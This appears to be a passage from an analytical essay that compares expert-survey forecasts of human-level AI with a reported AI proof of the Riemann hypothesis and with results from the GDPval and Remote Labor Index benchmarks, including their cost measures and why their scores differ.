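The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. An AI proof of it appeared in November 2026. The 2023 respondents had given 2050 as the date for solving a problem of this kind, which was about 24 years after the proof appeared and the latest date for any of the 39 tasks.

The proof meets the milestone's exact wording only if people gave the AI a list of problems and no other help. A mathematician who picked the Riemann hypothesis from the list, suggested an approach or pointed out a mistake partway through would have supplied the "more input" that the wording rules out. This condition distinguishes an AI that does mathematics on its own from one that assists mathematicians.

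Solving any long-standing unsolved problem on a suitable list would meet the milestone. The text gives a Millennium Prize problem only as an example, so a less famous result may have met it earlier.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* used a looser wording, asking whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60 percent chance. The Riemann proof meets the condition even if people contributed a good deal. The panel's forecast looks better than the one from 2023, though its experts answered two years later and predicted an easier event.

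The item about publishable theorems, which respondents expected five years sooner, is in some ways more demanding. It requires a system to prove theorems routinely and autonomously, and to come up with them itself. A machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still not meet this milestone, because Bernhard Riemann came up with the hypothesis. The 2016 and 2023 surveys both used the word "today" in this item, so the two groups of respondents were comparing machines with the journals of different years.

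The 2023 respondents had even expected the unsolved problem to be solved three years after HLMI. AI solved it before reaching HLMI, though it probably still can't wire a house. Anyone who had tried to date HLMI by the hardest task would quite likely have picked a problem like this one and been wrong. People made the same mistake about chess when they assumed that a task only the cleverest people can do must be among the last that machines master.

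A narrow task also involves much less than the job it resembles. AI Impacts warned readers of the 2016 results that machines should be able to do "math research" before they could replace a "math researcher", who also does other things. To find out whether machines can do a job, one has to test them on the work that people are paid for.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) resembles Nilsson's employment test, but it tests pieces of office work instead of whole jobs. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of digital tasks. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers. Each has 30 tasks, for a total of 1,320.

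People who do these jobs wrote the tasks from their own work. They had 14 years of experience on average, and each supplied a request, any files needed and the finished product. Other experts from the same occupation then ranked the human's work against the AI's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The main results cover 220 of the tasks.

The AI systems are therefore compared with experienced, well-regarded professionals, a higher standard than the "typical human" of 2012–2013. It is unclear whether these professionals would reach the 90th percentile that LEAP requires.

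In the first results, from October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders judged its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Two equally good professionals would each win about half the time, so a score near 50 percent is close to parity. The score isn't the share of tasks the model could do, because acceptable work can still lose to better work. When other experts reviewed the comparisons that OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but not as good. They rated about 29 percent of these losses bad or catastrophic, including about 3 percent that were catastrophic.

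GDPval also shows how much depends on the way one reads "more cheaply". An average task took the human nearly seven hours and cost $361 in wages. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper, which comes to about 76 cents. But an employer who doesn't trust the model has to pay someone to check its work, at about $86 a task, and to redo the work that isn't good enough. GPT-5 won 39 percent of the time, so the average cost with one attempt is

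0.76 + 86 + (1 − 0.39) × 361 ≈ $307

This is only 1.18 times cheaper than using a person from the start. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5 percent of the time, the same procedure cost more than doing without AI. The calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes and of the checking that human work often needs.

Nearly all of the $307 pays for human labor. The 2016 definition of HLMI requires "unaided" machines, which are very cheap only if nobody needs to check their output. In this kind of work, meeting the cost condition depends far more on reliability than on the price of computing.

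### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI systems on whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought most of the projects from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork who had already been paid to do them. The 240 projects include product designs, animations, architectural plans, games and data analyses. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

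An AI agent receives the original brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's work does. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. This standard is close to Müller and Bostrom's "at least as well as", except that the comparison is with one freelancer rather than a typical human.

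Mazeika and colleagues measure cost with what they call autoflation, the percentage fall in the price of the whole set of projects when each goes to the cheapest person or AI that can do it acceptably. Suppose people charge $200, $200 and $600 for three projects, and an AI can do one of the $200 projects acceptably for $10. The price of the set falls from $1,000 to $810, so autoflation is 19 percent. An AI has no effect on the figure if its work is unacceptable, however low its price, or if it costs more than a person.

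In the first results, also from October 2025, the top agent, Manus, had an automation rate of only 2.5 percent. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2 percent, so its successes were mostly on cheaper jobs. Evaluators found about 46 percent of the AI deliverables poor in quality and 36 percent incomplete. One kind of failure was a video that ran eight seconds instead of the eight minutes requested.

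| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | A specified office task | A whole freelance project |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Comparison human | Experienced professional | The freelancer who did the job |
| To pass | Experts rank it equal or better | A client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well |
| Cost measure | Cost with checking and redoing | Fall in the price of all the projects |
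| Best first result | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |

These scores are for 2025 models, which have had several successors, so they don't show what AI could do in late 2026. Scores on GDPval had already been rising roughly linearly with each new OpenAI model. On the Remote Labor Index, newer agents generally beat older ones in direct comparisons, even though almost all their projects failed.

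### Why the two tests disagree

Both results are for GPT-5, so a difference between models can't explain the gap between 39 and 1.7 percent. Task length probably explains little of it. The average project in the Remote Labor Index is about four times as long as the average GDPval task. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 17,000 ratings of AI work on O\*NET tasks that involve text, from people with experience of the jobs in question. From a starting success rate of 60 percent, making a task ten times longer lowered the rate by only about 8 percentage points.

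The kind of work matters more. Much of GDPval consists of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of video, sound, 3D models and interactive design. According to Mazeika and colleagues, agents often failed because they couldn't check such work and fix their mistakes. The agents did well on writing, collecting data from websites, simple data visualizations and some audio and image jobs. Mertens and colleagues tested only text, so their finding about length may not hold for an animated film.

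A whole project also has more ways to fail than a single task. Suppose a project has ten parts, an agent gets each one right 70 percent of the time, and the client needs all ten to be right. The agent then completes fewer than 3 percent of projects (0.7 to the tenth power), although it does most of the work correctly. Real projects are less tidy, and mistakes tend to occur together, but the example shows how an agent can do fairly well on tasks and still score very badly on projects.

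GDPval also removes some of the work by explaining each task in full. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to figure out the context. The full instructions can't account for most of the gap, since the freelance briefs were complete too. But working out what needs doing is a large part of many jobs, and neither test includes much of it.

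The disagreement resembles the gap between the survey dates for all tasks and for all occupations. A respondent who pictured a GDPval request would have had good reason to give a different date from one who pictured a client's whole project. But even a whole project is only part of an occupation. A freelance architect, for example, also has to find clients, talk to them, and adapt when they change their minds.

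The standard of quality can also change the result. Mertens and colleagues had workers rate how a manager would see the AI's answer. By their fitted curves, about 63 percent of answers to hour-long tasks were at least minimally sufficient without edits, 52 percent were at least of average quality and just over a quarter were superior. These figures pool more than 40 models, some old and small. The models and tasks were the same for each standard, so the choice of wording alone, whether "sufficient", "at least as well as" or "better than" human workers, makes a large difference.

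### Clauses that no test covers

The tests measure some parts of the definitions. Both include a human comparison and a way to count costs. In each, one system does all the work, so a high score would be some evidence against J. Mark Bishop's doubt that a single machine could master most professions.

Their coverage of work is much narrower. GDPval includes 44 of the 831 occupations for which Patwardhan and colleagues calculated total wages, and its 220 main tasks correspond to 208 of 1,470 tasks in O\*NET, about 14 percent. It leaves out physical work, communication between people, proprietary software and anything that depends heavily on unwritten know-how. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and omits tutoring, project management and other work that involves clients or a team. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that completed every project could still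 be worse than people at the kinds of work the index omits. Mertens and colleagues warn that their success rates don't translate directly into shares of jobs automated.

This is too little evidence to tell whether AI meets even the "most human professions" wording, let alone LEAP's definition of AGI. Testing LEAP's definition properly would need a good sample of tasks from every non-physical occupation, and enough professionals in each to measure 90th-percentile performance.

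Passing a sample of tasks cannot confirm that an AI system can do "every task". Suppose a model passed all 220 of GDPval's main tasks, and that these were a random selection from a much larger body of work. By a standard statistical rule (3 divided by 220, with 95 percent confidence), it could still fail up to about 1.4 percent of the rest, or about 20 tasks in a list of 1,470. Grading adds further uncertainty, since two experts agreed on a comparison only 71 percent of the time. One clear failure, however, is enough to show that HLMI in the 2016 sense has not arrived.
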